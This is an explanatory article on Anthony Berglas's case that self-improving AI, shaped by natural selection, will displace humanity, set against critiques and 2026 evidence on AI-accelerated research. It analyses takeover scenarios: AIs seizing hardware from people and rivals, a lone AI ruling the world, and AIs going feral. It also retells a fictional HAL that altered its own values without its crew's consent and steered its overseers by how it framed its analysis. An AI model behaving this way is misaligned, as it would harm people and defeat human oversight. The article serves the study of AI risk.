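# Anthony Berglas's argument that superintelligent AI will displace humanity

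## Who is Anthony Berglas, and what have they written about AI?

Anthony Berglas is an Australian software engineer who has argued since 2008 that intelligent machines will probably displace humanity. He argues that once a computer can program about as well as people do, it can work on its own program, and each improved version will be better at making the next. Such machines would compete for computing hardware and other resources, and the survivors would be those best at getting and keeping them, even at people's expense. Berglas made this case in an essay, a forum post and a self-published book, and for a time proposed banning faster computer chips to prevent this outcome.

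### Work in software

Berglas came to the subject as a working programmer. They created and maintained SimpleORM, an open-source Java library that moves data between the objects in a running program and the tables of a database. In *Object-Relational Mapping in Java with SimpleORM* (2005), an article for the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, two engineers at Wingspan Technology called the library mature and said they had made it their main link to databases because it was small and easy to configure, and did little beyond its job. The *SimpleORM* page on SourceForge, a site that hosts open-source projects, links to berglas.org, where the essay on AI also appears, so the programmer and the essayist are the same person. Berglas signs the essays as "Dr", without naming a university or a subject.

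One of those essays is about ordinary software. In the deadpan *Why it is Important that Software Projects Fail*, Berglas (2008) argues that society depends on the failure of large software projects. Berglas starts from Parkinson's law, the 1955 observation that bureaucracies grow regardless of how much work they have to do, and adds the corollary that no amount of automation makes a bureaucracy smaller or more efficient.

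The test case is the Australian Tax Office. In 1955, with clerks and a typing pool, it cost A£66.7 million, or 1.33% of GDP. In 2007, with nearly everything computerised, it cost AU$11.4 billion, or 1.23%. (A table in the essay gives a tenth of the 1955 amount, apparently by mistake.) Over the same years the tax act and its regulations grew from 1,324 pages to 15,698. As a share of GDP, the office's cost per page of law had fallen to about a thirteenth of its 1955 level, but politicians and officials had used nearly all of that gain to make more law. Berglas had also seen from the inside a failed government portal, meant to automate more than two hundred permits and fees, which cost taxpayers a few tens of millions of dollars. Berglas writes that if it had worked, officials could easily have created hundreds more permits.

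The essay is a joke with a serious point, and the evidence is thin. Berglas compares two years at one agency and assumes that the office did essentially the same job in both. But Berglas's own examples of added complexity include a goods and services tax and a retirement savings scheme, neither of which the office had to run in 1955. The essay still matters to the later argument about AI, because Berglas lists it in the AI essay's bibliography as showing that people do not really need computers at all, and anyone who believes that would think a ban on faster chips would lose little.

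### The essay of 2008

Berglas wrote the first version of the AI essay in the same year. *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* (Berglas, 2008) begins from a similar view of ordinary software. Word processors, spreadsheets, databases and email all existed by the 1980s, and since then hardware has become much faster while programs have become slower to match. Berglas treats artificial intelligence as the exception, because slow progress has continued there in the background. The essay then discusses the power of computer hardware and the small size of the human genome, surveys AI techniques, turns to evolution, and responds to the objection that people could just switch off a dangerous machine. It discusses the chip ban near the end. The tone is closer to a blog than to a journal, and at one point Berglas suggests that patent lawyers might save humanity by making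 AI too expensive to develop.

Berglas kept revising the text, reached a ninth draft in January 2012, and later added a notice at the top referring readers to the book's website.

The essay is about what would now be called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. An AGI could learn chess, then keep a company's accounts, then write a better chess program. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could beat a world champion but do nothing else. Berglas referred only to "truly intelligent" computers in 2008 and adopted the term AGI later.

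Such a machine would be capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites its own program so that each version is better at making the next. Berglas illustrates this by rewriting the television interview with HAL, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a real AI might have given it. This HAL began its career by reviewing its own code. It found 10,345 errors and made 5,345 improvements, and the new version then found 234 more errors that the earlier ones had kept it from finding. Berglas compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, with small gains while the machine can barely improve itself and very large ones later. They point out that no other technology works this way; aeroplanes, for example, do not design new aeroplanes.

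The rapid rise in machine intelligence that would follow is called the singularity. An example would be a program that went from the level of a novice programmer to far beyond its makers in a few months, and whose work they could no longer follow.

The other half of the essay rests on natural selection, the process by which variants that are better at surviving and copying themselves become more common. When a patient takes an antibiotic, the few bacteria that can resist it survive and divide, and soon most of the remaining bacteria are resistant. Berglas expects the same of programs, and calls it "very tautological" that whatever AIs exist in the future will be the ones that survived.

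### What came from others

Berglas acknowledges in his annotated bibliography that the self-improvement half of his argument was not new in 2008. He lists a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make. Berglas adds in brackets that this is because such a machine could program itself. The word "singularity" came from a 1993 paper by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Berglas calls the term "trendy" and complains that Vinge's subtitle promises advice on how to survive but the paper doesn't provide it.

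In the same entry, Berglas says they developed the essay's ideas largely independently of Vinge and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Outsiders can't check this, and "largely" allows for some influence. But the claim is plausible, because a programmer who starts from the idea that a program might write programs can arrive at runaway improvement without much help.

Berglas argued against Yudkowsky's concept of "friendly AI", meaning an AI designed to act reliably in humanity's interest. If asked to rid the world of a disease, a friendly AI would look for a cure and would never treat killing the patients as a solution. Berglas thought the idea was very nice but probably wishful thinking.

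The most revealing entry concerns Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who in 2007 tried to work out what goals a self-improving machine would have. His answer is based on instrumental goals, which an agent seeks because they help with almost any other goal. A program whose only task is to play chess cannot play once someone has turned it off, so it has a reason to stay on. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) summarise this line of thought as the claim that ordinary microeconomic theory is enough to predict that capable AIs with very different aims will all tend to protect themselves and gather resources. Berglas comments that Omohundro tries to derive goals from economics rather than evolution, but that "evolution drives economic behaviour."

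That short objection marks the main difference between Berglas and the rest. Omohundro and Yudkowsky start from whatever goal the designers build in and ask what a clever machine would do with it. Berglas asks which machines would still be running after a long competition. His approach has a precedent in Samuel Butler's "Darwin Among the Machines", published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Berglas's bibliography omits Butler but includes Fred Hoyle's *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 television series and book in which aliens invade the earth by sending it a computer program.

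### The forum post and the book

When Berglas next wrote about AI, much of the debate among people worried about it was about goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. One superintelligent machine might want to help humanity, while another, equally intelligent, might want to make as many paper clips as possible. Berglas attacked the thesis in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many of these debates took place. In the post he invites readers to review a late draft of his coming book, which went on sale in February 2015. A comment gives the post's score as of 15 October, so the post most likely dates from the autumn of 2014.

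Berglas's position had hardened by then. The 2008 essay treats staying alive at least partly as an instrumental goal, because an AI must continue to exist in order to study the universe or even to prolong human life. In the post, Berglas rejects this and argues that existence is an agent's one ultimate goal, which Berglas calls the "super goal", and that every other aim serves it. On this view, making toast is how a toaster stays in existence, because a toaster that does not cook toast ends up in a rubbish tip.

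Much then depends on value drift, a change in an agent's goals over time through error, learning or self-modification. The rewritten HAL in the earlier essay is an example. HAL says that it rebuilt its own "emotional state engine" because certain conflicts had made it uneasy, and that the conflicts are now resolved. The human crew had no say in how they were resolved. If goals can shift like this, an AI that starts with a harmless goal may not keep it.

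LessWrong's readers disliked the post. According to the comment of 15 October, it had a score of −13 with 24% of votes positive, which works out to 6 votes for and 19 against. In another comment, a reader noted that one had to go back more than a hundred posts to find anything voted down so strongly. Some of the criticism was about presentation. Berglas had pasted in long extracts from the book, and one reader found the post "Really long and full of unsupported statements". Among those who engaged with the argument, one thought the main point quite valid if Berglas meant "goal" only in the sense that genes have the function of copying themselves, and several argued at length over whether a machine able to protect its goals would let them drift at all. Berglas replied to many of the comments and said they would use the best counterexamples.

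Berglas published the book within months. The e-book, *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, came out on 28 February 2015, and the 484-page paperback, *When Computers Can Think*, followed on 8 March through the self-publishing service CreateSpace. According to the publisher's description, the book begins with arguments for and against the idea that computers will eventually think, and some discussion of what words like "creative" and "self aware" can mean when applied to a machine.

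The second part, the longest, describes how AI worked at the time: logic-based systems, Bayesian expert systems (programs that reason with probabilities), vision, speech, robotics, and models of the brain. Berglas had wanted such a survey for years. The bibliography of the 2008 essay includes a placeholder, with "???" as the author, for a good paper on real progress in AI that would offer more analysis than journalism and less detail than a textbook. Berglas eventually wrote the survey themselves, with the stated purpose of tying philosophical talk about machine minds to existing techniques. It is moderately technical but aimed at general readers.

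Berglas also expects intelligent machines to arrive as a succession of increasingly capable software tools, each released and used in the real world, and the book considers how the half-intelligent ones will affect society along the way. Part III discusses where an AGI's drives might come from and compares animals whose ways of life have given them moral values unlike ours. In the extracts in the forum post, Berglas lists how an AGI's situation would differ from a person's (it can move between computers, does not die of old age, consists of parts it can swap, and keeps modifying its own mind) and then asks which human feelings would be useful in that situation. Parental love, for example, would not be, because an AGI does not need children to replace it.

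### How far the work was noticed

Berglas self-published all of this work, and it received little attention in the academic literature. The clearest example is a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy of proposed responses to the risk of catastrophe from AGI, published in the physics journal *Physica Scripta* in December 2014. They cite the January 2012 draft of the essay as an unpublished manuscript and discuss its proposal for a chip ban. In a note, they add that Berglas had since told them of having changed position on the ban.

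The evolutionary argument, which Berglas cared about more, appears in the survey in another form and without Berglas's name. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that slow AGI development, which many people find reassuring, could be just as bad as fast development. It would give many AGIs time to compete, and those least burdened with goals such as respect for human values might prevail.

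## How and when did Berglas expect human-level AI to arrive?

Berglas gives no date for human-level AI. Berglas claims that computer hardware is almost sufficient and that the missing part is software. Nobody knows how to write an intelligent program, but a few good ideas might be enough, so the change could come suddenly. Berglas admits that the problem may be too hard for people to solve, but thinks it extremely reckless to count on that. The essay supports this view with rough estimates of how much computing a brain does and how much DNA it takes to specify one.

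### The hardware estimate

Berglas starts from speech recognition, which both brains and computers could do. Berglas writes that an ordinary desktop could recognise speech with "almost human competence". In people, a few fairly well-defined areas of the brain do this work, and Berglas estimates that they take up "well over 0.01%" of the brain's volume. If one desktop can do the work of one ten-thousandth of a brain, 10,000 desktops can do the work of a whole brain.

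The larger the share of the brain used for speech, the fewer desktops are needed. If speech takes up 0.1% of the brain, 1,000 desktops are enough, and if it takes up 1%, 100 are enough. Berglas's figure for the share is a minimum, so 10,000 desktops is a maximum.

A desktop of the time performed several billion operations per second. If we take three billion, Berglas's estimate for the brain comes to 30 trillion operations per second. Nvidia rates its B200, a chip now common in AI data centres, at about 2,250 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 75 brains by this measure. The comparison is loose, because the chip reaches that speed only on huge blocks of simple arithmetic. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer passed 1,000 trillion operations per second in 2008, the year of the first draft, so on Berglas's figures the hardware already existed then. Berglas partly concedes this, writing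 that existing machines may already be powerful enough if someone combines them into supercomputers or botnets (networks of hijacked computers).

The doubtful part of the estimate is the speech recognition. Programs of that period turned sound into text, with many mistakes, while the brain areas that Berglas names also work out what a sentence means and help compose a reply. If the desktop did only a hundredth of the work of those brain areas, the estimate rises a hundredfold, to slightly more than one B200.

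Berglas also gives the figures needed for another estimate but does not multiply them. A brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, each with about 7,000 connections, and a neuron can fire about 200 times per second. Counting one operation per connection per firing gives 140,000 trillion operations per second, nearly 5,000 times the speech-based figure. About 62 B200s could perform that many operations, but storing the connections at one byte each would take more than 3,000. The largest AI data centres have far more chips than that, so the claim that hardware would soon be sufficient holds even on this higher estimate.

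### The genome estimate

The second calculation treats DNA as the brain's source code. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. Berglas uses 700, roughly the capacity of a CD, and reduces that figure in three steps. Genes make up about 1.5% of the DNA, perhaps 10% of the genes relate to intelligence, and about 1% of the gene regions differ between humans and chimpanzees. The result is 0.01 megabytes, or about four typed pages.

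Berglas concludes that if so little code separates people from chimpanzees, a few insights might solve the problem of AI. He also concludes that going beyond the human level may not be much harder than reaching it, if such a small change produced such a large gain in intelligence.

The least safe factor is the 1.5%, because DNA outside the genes includes switches that control when and where each gene is active. Changes to those switches can affect how a brain grows. Berglas also gives a larger difference from chimpanzees for this DNA, 5%, but leaves it out of the sum. The 10% is a guess. The estimate changes as follows when each of these factors goes:

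| Assumption | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berglas's own | 700 MB × 10% × 1.5% × 1% | 0.01 MB |
| Count all DNA, not only genes | 700 MB × 10% × 1% | 0.7 MB |
| Also use the 5% difference | 700 MB × 10% × 5% | 3.5 MB |
| Also drop the 10% guess | 700 MB × 5% | 35 MB |

So the 0.01 megabytes could easily be too low by a factor of several hundred. This weakens Berglas's argument less than one might expect, because even 3.5 megabytes is about the size of a phone photo. He says that our DNA has no room for a large and arbitrary program, even if the "junk" DNA turns out to matter.

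It is harder to infer from a small genome that the problem is easy. The 0.01 megabytes encodes only changes to a chimpanzee, so it is useless without the chimpanzee. A short program can also be hard to find, just as a twelve-character password can take more than a lifetime to guess. The human changes arose after natural selection had acted on an enormous number of animals, and a programmer may or may not have a quicker way to find them.

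The genome does not contain what a brain learns after birth. By Berglas's figures, an adult brain has 700 trillion connections, more than 100,000 for every bit in the genome, so genes can set the rules by which a brain wires itself but can't list the wiring. Berglas knows this, and claims only that the genome encodes the "core algorithms and structures" that let a baby become intelligent. A short genome is good evidence that a learning system can have a short description, but it is no evidence that the learning itself takes few resources.

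The code that defines and trains a large language model is likewise short compared with what the model learns. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion learned numbers, which take up about 800 gigabytes, more than a thousand times the size of the human genome. Meta needed over 15 trillion fragments of text and thousands of chips to produce them. Berglas had written that progress in AI was "rarely limited by the speed and power of modern computer hardware", which was a fair description when people wrote the programs by hand. Once programs relied mostly on training, more hardware led to better software, so the two were no longer separate problems.

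### From programmer to self-improver

Berglas reasons that if people can build a machine about as intelligent as themselves, that machine must be able to understand and improve a copy of itself, which leads to recursive self-improvement.

The first step is too quick. Large teams build AI, drawing on decades of other people's work, so a machine as good as one programmer adds one programmer to the team. The argument still works because, as Berglas points out elsewhere in the essay, software is trivial to duplicate. A company with one such machine can soon have as many as its hardware will run.

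The second step needs a condition that Berglas doesn't state, although his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction implies it. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. The reaction runs away if each split causes more than one further split on average, and dies out if it causes fewer than one. Self-improvement can slow down in a similar way. If the first round makes a program 10 points better, the second 5, the third 2.5 and so on, the program improves forever but never gains 20 points in total. For an explosion, each round has to lead to at least as much improvement in the next, even after the easy improvements have been made. Berglas's only evidence that this would happen is his genome argument, from which he concludes that superhuman intelligence may not be much harder to achieve than human intelligence.

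In Berglas's HAL interview, the gains from self-correction shrink rather than accelerate. HAL found 10,345 errors in its own code on the first pass, 234 on the second, and none since. Its larger advance came from moving to new hardware with a much more parallel design, which required it to reprogram its intelligence completely. By the time of the interview, no human could follow its program. Asked how it judges what makes a good set of emotions, HAL replies that it uses its previous emotional state to assess the next one, so it never applies an outside standard.

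In *When Computers Can Think, the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, Berglas expects a succession of tools that would reach the same point more slowly. The book reviews the history of earlier technologies to help judge how those tools would affect society. HAL's interview has a hint of this too. When the interviewer assumes that the Astronautical Union decided to launch the mission, HAL answers that technically it did, but that HAL carried out all the analysis and presented it so that the Union would see the need. A tool can gain that kind of influence without rewriting its own code.

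The two accounts are compatible, since the tools could improve gradually up to the point where they take over their own development, but they differ on how much warning people would get. In the essay, Berglas expected autonomous robots to raise awareness but feared that by then it might be too late.

### What happened

Berglas expected intelligence to come from a mixture of techniques: logic for describing categories and their properties, Bayesian networks for reasoning about probabilities, decision trees, and some neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large arrays of numbers). Berglas called the mixture an *Eierlegende Wollmilchsau*, a German joke animal that lays eggs and gives wool, milk and pork. Neural networks were only a small part of it. Berglas admired their "uncanny ability" to learn from noisy data but thought they would probably be of limited use for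 higher reasoning.

That forecast was wrong. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, and they do mathematics at the highest level. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Within a day there was also a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Berglas had expected AI to do much of its thinking with logic, but here a neural network found the proof and a logic program checked it.

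Other forecasts were more accurate. Berglas expected driverless cars in the suburbs "much sooner than later", with people perhaps monitoring them remotely at first. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and its remote staff advise cars that get stuck. Berglas also complained that what neural networks learn is unintelligible, and it is still very hard to interpret. This matters for self-improvement, because HAL improved itself by reading its own code. Neither people nor machines can correct a large neural network line by line. Today's models instead help people write the training code and run the experiments that produce the next model.

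The best public evidence on how far this has gone is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic makes Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent over eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

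The published part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the score has risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgement.

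The AI described in METR's assessment falls well short of HAL. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and adds "We are not there yet." Much of the help AI gives is more ordinary. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that one researcher told METR people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI they try far more ideas. Another researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

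In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how this could be true even though the company's progress has only doubled in speed. Progress comes from larger training runs as well as better software, so software has to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4 to 9 times as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the required speedup may now be about 10 times.

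Berglas left out the condition in the last step, which is that AI has to help more and more to keep progress at its new speed as ideas become harder to find. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Forecasters have also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

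Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of the acceleration to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but researchers also use computing power to test their ideas. If AI makes them faster, the company has good reason to buy more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing to the power 0.45. Quadrupling labour alone multiplies progress by about 2.1, while quadrupling both multiplies it by four. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. If that is right, the loop depends partly on the supply of chips and can't go faster than a company can obtain them.

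Some researchers expect a much longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

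## Why does Berglas think natural selection would turn AI against people?

Berglas thinks people are kind because kindness helped their ancestors raise children. He argues that an AI would have no such ancestors, and that competition for hardware would favour AIs that take what they need from people. The argument is fairly strong if people have already lost control of which AIs run, but much weaker as a reason to think they will lose it.

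### The argument in the essay

Berglas points out that all our ancestors had grandchildren, so the feelings we inherited are mostly ones that helped with that. Parents who love their children spend food and time on them. People also survive better in tribes, and a tribe stops helping anyone who never helps others. We therefore care most about our children, then our siblings, then our tribe, and we kill members of other tribes "if necessary".

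An AI needs no children, so it has no use for parental love, and it has little use for a tribe. A person who wants to do more than one body can has to work with other people, but an AI that gets hold of another computer can run itself there, replacing whatever was running before. The extra hardware makes it more intelligent, which helps it get still more hardware. Berglas expects this to leave a single AI in control of the world.

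People use resources that this AI could use, and they might endanger it by wrecking the planet. Berglas allows that a few might survive in isolated places, but asks why the AI would spend even 1% of the world's resources on them. He adds that evolution has left no other human-like species alive. This gives his argument some support, but researchers still disagree about how far our species caused those extinctions.

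Berglas also describes a more ordinary source of hostility. People want to beat rival politicians, companies and countries, and will use AI to do it, so AI's first competitive goals may come from its owners.

### What the argument needs

Berglas admits that "the ones that survive will have survived" is a tautology. It would be just as true if every surviving AI were devoted to looking after people, so his prediction also depends on several facts about the world. The AI safety researcher Hendrycks defends most of them in more detail in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others.

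Natural selection requires more than one AI. Hendrycks expects AIs to spread gradually as companies and armies adapt their own versions, which is what has happened so far. But a commenter on Berglas's forum post pointed out that genes also spread by luck, which matters most in small populations. If there were only five AIs in the world, the best competitor could easily lose by chance.

For natural selection to apply, AIs must also inherit traits, with some variation. They can do this through imitation, without reproducing. Hendrycks gives the example of Microsoft, which gave up Internet Explorer and built its successor on the same technology as Google's Chrome browser, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

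Natural selection requires scarce hardware, because otherwise a less efficient AI could keep running beside a better one indefinitely. Berglas argues that there will never be enough hardware to run every program that someone could write. Selection also needs time, which Hendrycks measures in generations. A human generation takes decades, while an AI might produce a new version of itself in minutes.

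Selection could still favour helpful AIs. Berglas notes in the forum post that people have bred horses to be fast and pigs to be fat. The argument therefore depends on a further premise, that AIs do better by taking from people than by serving them. Hendrycks supports this premise by comparing an AI told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can and can sometimes also profit by breaking the law, so companies that use it will tend to do better and others will copy them, even if no one intends harm. But breaking the law is an advantage only if the AI accurately judges the risk of getting caught and the penalties are low enough, and people can change the penalties.

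### Existence as the only goal

In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that survival is the "super goal" that all other goals serve, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom treat it as a means to other goals. On this view, an apple tree makes juicy apples because people then look after the tree, and its genes persist. An AI makes paper clips because its owners would otherwise turn it off, though neither the tree nor the AI has to know why it does what it does.

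Suppose several superintelligent paper-clip makers are running outside human control, and an error makes one of them lose the goal of making paper clips. It no longer uses resources on paper clips as the others do, so it gets better at staying in existence and over time displaces them all. Berglas compares an AI's original goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but will not stand up again by itself once it falls.

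Berglas sees the same competition inside each machine. An AI has many components, and when a better theorem prover becomes available, the old one goes out of use, or "dies". In another example, three AIs called Alice, Bob and Carol share new components until they are practically the same AI. Then Alice develops a component for game theory and withholds it to dominate the others. Alice loses, and Bob and Carol extract the component and install it in themselves before taking over Alice's hardware.

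The example shows that when an AI's goal is to exist, it is unclear what has to exist. Alice is gone, but its best part is still running. Berglas partly sees this difficulty, remarking that an AI that replaces itself with a better version has arguably committed suicide. Pressed in the comments, Berglas answered that what counts for an AI is the lineage of its code, as genes count for people. But code from one lineage can end up in several rival machines, so this doesn't settle what an AI would try to protect.

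### How fast would the paper-clip maker lose?

Berglas gives no numbers, but in an invented example, two AIs start with equal amounts of hardware. One uses all its resources to grow and grows 10% per period. The other uses a few to make paper clips and grows 9%. The ratio of the first AI's size to the second's rises by a factor of 1.10 ÷ 1.09 each period, so the first is 100 times as large after ln 100 ÷ ln(1.10 ÷ 1.09), or about 504 periods.

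A small handicap is therefore enough given time, but the hardware would run out long before 504 periods, by which point the faster AI would have grown about 700 billion billion times larger. If each AI starts with a thousandth of all hardware, together they will fill it after about 68 periods, when the faster one has only 1.9 times as much as its rival. After that, the faster AI can grow only by taking machines from the other, and its success depends on how well each defends its own.

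The paper-clip maker also has two ways to avoid losing, both of which came up in the comments. The first is to wait. If it makes no paper clips until it is safe, it grows at 10% too and never falls behind. Waiting is worthwhile if it values a paper clip next period at more than about 91% of one now (1 ÷ 1.10), because the hardware it saves can make 10% more paper clips by then. An impatient paper-clip maker would lose to a patient one. But selection would then remove impatience and not the goal of making paper clips, because an AI that is postponing its paper clips behaves just like one that doesn't want any.

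The second is to remove competitors early. In Berglas's story, the AI that loses its goal is one of several similar machines. If they are all the same size when this happens, it needs about 76 periods to become twice as large as any one of the others, and they could act together against it before then. A rival that arrives later with a thousandth of an established AI's hardware, growing faster by the same margin, needs about 756 periods to catch up. That gives the established AI time to notice it and shut it down.

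### Would an AI let its goals change?

One reader of Berglas's post argued that the first paper-clip-making AI would spend resources on guarding its goal against drift, because this would produce more paper clips in the long run. Another added that an AI that fails to guard its values will drift until it reaches values that it does guard. Berglas replied that the drift would end when the AI valued existence, because selection would then keep that value in place.

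The reply works only if guarding a goal takes a lot of resources or is unreliable. One commenter gave a good reason to think it is unreliable. An AI that wants to keep its goal while improving itself has to predict the behavior of a successor more complex and capable than itself. This supports Berglas's argument, but the same commenter also pointed out that the standard orthogonality thesis does not deal with how agents change. Berglas agreed that the thesis is "obviously sound for an instant" and that the real issue is whether goals are stable. This concedes most of what the post's title claims, because an argument about which goals last under competition doesn't contradict Bostrom's claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal.

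In the April 2026 LessWrong post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a writer using the name lumpenspace begins by accepting that a brilliant paper-clip maker is possible but denying that competition would be likely to produce one. The main argument is that its goal would put such an AI at a disadvantage. As its understanding of physics changed, it would have to keep working out what counts as a "paper clip", a rough human category for bits of bent wire. It would also have to turn down changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. Lumpenspace therefore expects it to lose to rivals that pursue intelligence for its own sake.

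How much this matters depends on how much keeping the goal slows growth. Suppose it slows growth by a hundredth as much as the paper clips did in the invented case, so the rival grows 9.99% instead of 9%. A hundredfold lead would then take about 50,000 periods. Lumpenspace doesn't estimate the slowdown, but lists findings that would count against the view, such as self-modifying systems that keep arbitrary inherited goals without drifting.

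Critics objected that even the strong form of the orthogonality thesis is about what a skilled designer could build, and that some goals are of course more likely than others to emerge from competition. Another wrote that people know their values are an accident of evolution and care about them anyway, so an AI could do the same. A third pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, and suggested that vast numbers of simple, fast-changing programs might beat a few very intelligent ones. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with people for control, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than the ants could adapt. The ant example is less of a problem for Berglas, because his argument requires only that the survivors be good at surviving.

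### Is survival a goal or only a result?

Several readers thought Berglas had confused what selection produces with what an agent is trying to do. Deep Blue's makers would have abandoned it if it had played chess badly, but the program had no goal of staying in existence. A designer could even build an AI that does one task and then shuts down.

Berglas challenged readers to find a human goal that does not serve survival or reproduction, and explained dancing as courtship and moral feeling as a way of fitting in. One reader offered suicide, dying for strangers and choosing celibacy. Berglas called these good counterexamples and promised to use them, but replied that such behaviour is rare. Berglas later conceded that evolutionary thinking "can explain just about anything", which is a serious weakness in this argument. As the same reader pointed out, if "survival" is broad enough to cover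 all these cases, it can't be used to predict whether an AI would survive by befriending people or by getting rid of them.

The claim about a "super goal" is not true of every agent. Berglas's warning does not depend on it, because selection can change how a population behaves even if none of its members has a goal of surviving.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues tested this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) with groups of 20 AI agents. All ran on the same version of Claude and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and answered arithmetic questions over 25 rounds, earning 100 units for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with one whose instructions were a reworded copy of a successful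 agent's.

At the start, the agents averaged 309 tokens per answer, so a typical agent lost about 209 units a round and would go bankrupt in the fifth. By the last round, the average had dropped to 160 tokens and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%, because the model does arithmetic badly when it can't write out its working. One set of late instructions included the line "Silence is mandatory". In a second market, where tokens were free and a wrong answer cost 500 units, accuracy rose to 94%. In a third group, where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy went from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant.

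No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so none could have been trying to survive. The experiment also produced a trait that nobody had directly rewarded, since the first market charged for length and errors made no difference. It still differs greatly from Berglas's scenario, because the agents didn't compete directly or seize anything from each other, and real customers would often notice that nine answers in ten were wrong.

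### One AI or many?

If a single AI wins early, it has no rivals and selection between AIs stops. Berglas accepts this in the post but doubts that it would last, because an AI that controlled the world would have to run on many computers, with many partly independent processes, and its components would go on competing. Lumpenspace's related reply is that a lone ruler would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't fully predict, all of which reward intelligence.

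Berglas's reply is weaker than it seems. The AI replaces its old theorem prover because it judges that the new one proves theorems better. It selects its own parts, as a breeder selects animals, and would have good reason to reject a part that tried to take over. Animal bodies face a similar problem, since each cell could in principle multiply at the expense of the rest. Some do, causing cancer, but most bodies keep it under control for long enough to reproduce.

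This argument is also in tension with the other half of Berglas's case, recursive self-improvement. If an AI can improve itself from novice to superhuman in months, the first to do so may win before selection has had time to act. Its goals would then be whatever its makers gave it, by design or by mistake. Natural selection matters most if AI improves slowly and many versions compete for years.

### People as breeders

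The most developed objection is that people already decide which AIs get copied. *The Selfish Machine?*, a reply to Hendrycks by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, compares AI to domestic animals. Dogs have gone through intense selection, and many breeds became meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. AI developers likewise choose which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself.

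Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and armies may want dangerous machines. They also accept that market competition can lead to results no company intended, but they point to aviation, where airlines compete hard and flying has become much safer because passengers and regulators punish crashes. They agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if AIs were to "go feral", copying themselves and competing without human supervision.

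In 2014, a commenter raised a short version of this objection with Berglas, writing that people were already choosing artificial assistants that seem friendly. Berglas answered that the argument assumes self-improvement, "so that people will no longer be controlling the AI". The loss of control is therefore a premise, and although natural selection might explain what happens afterwards, Berglas needs some other reason to expect the loss, such as competition between owners or an AI's instrumental reasons for resisting them.

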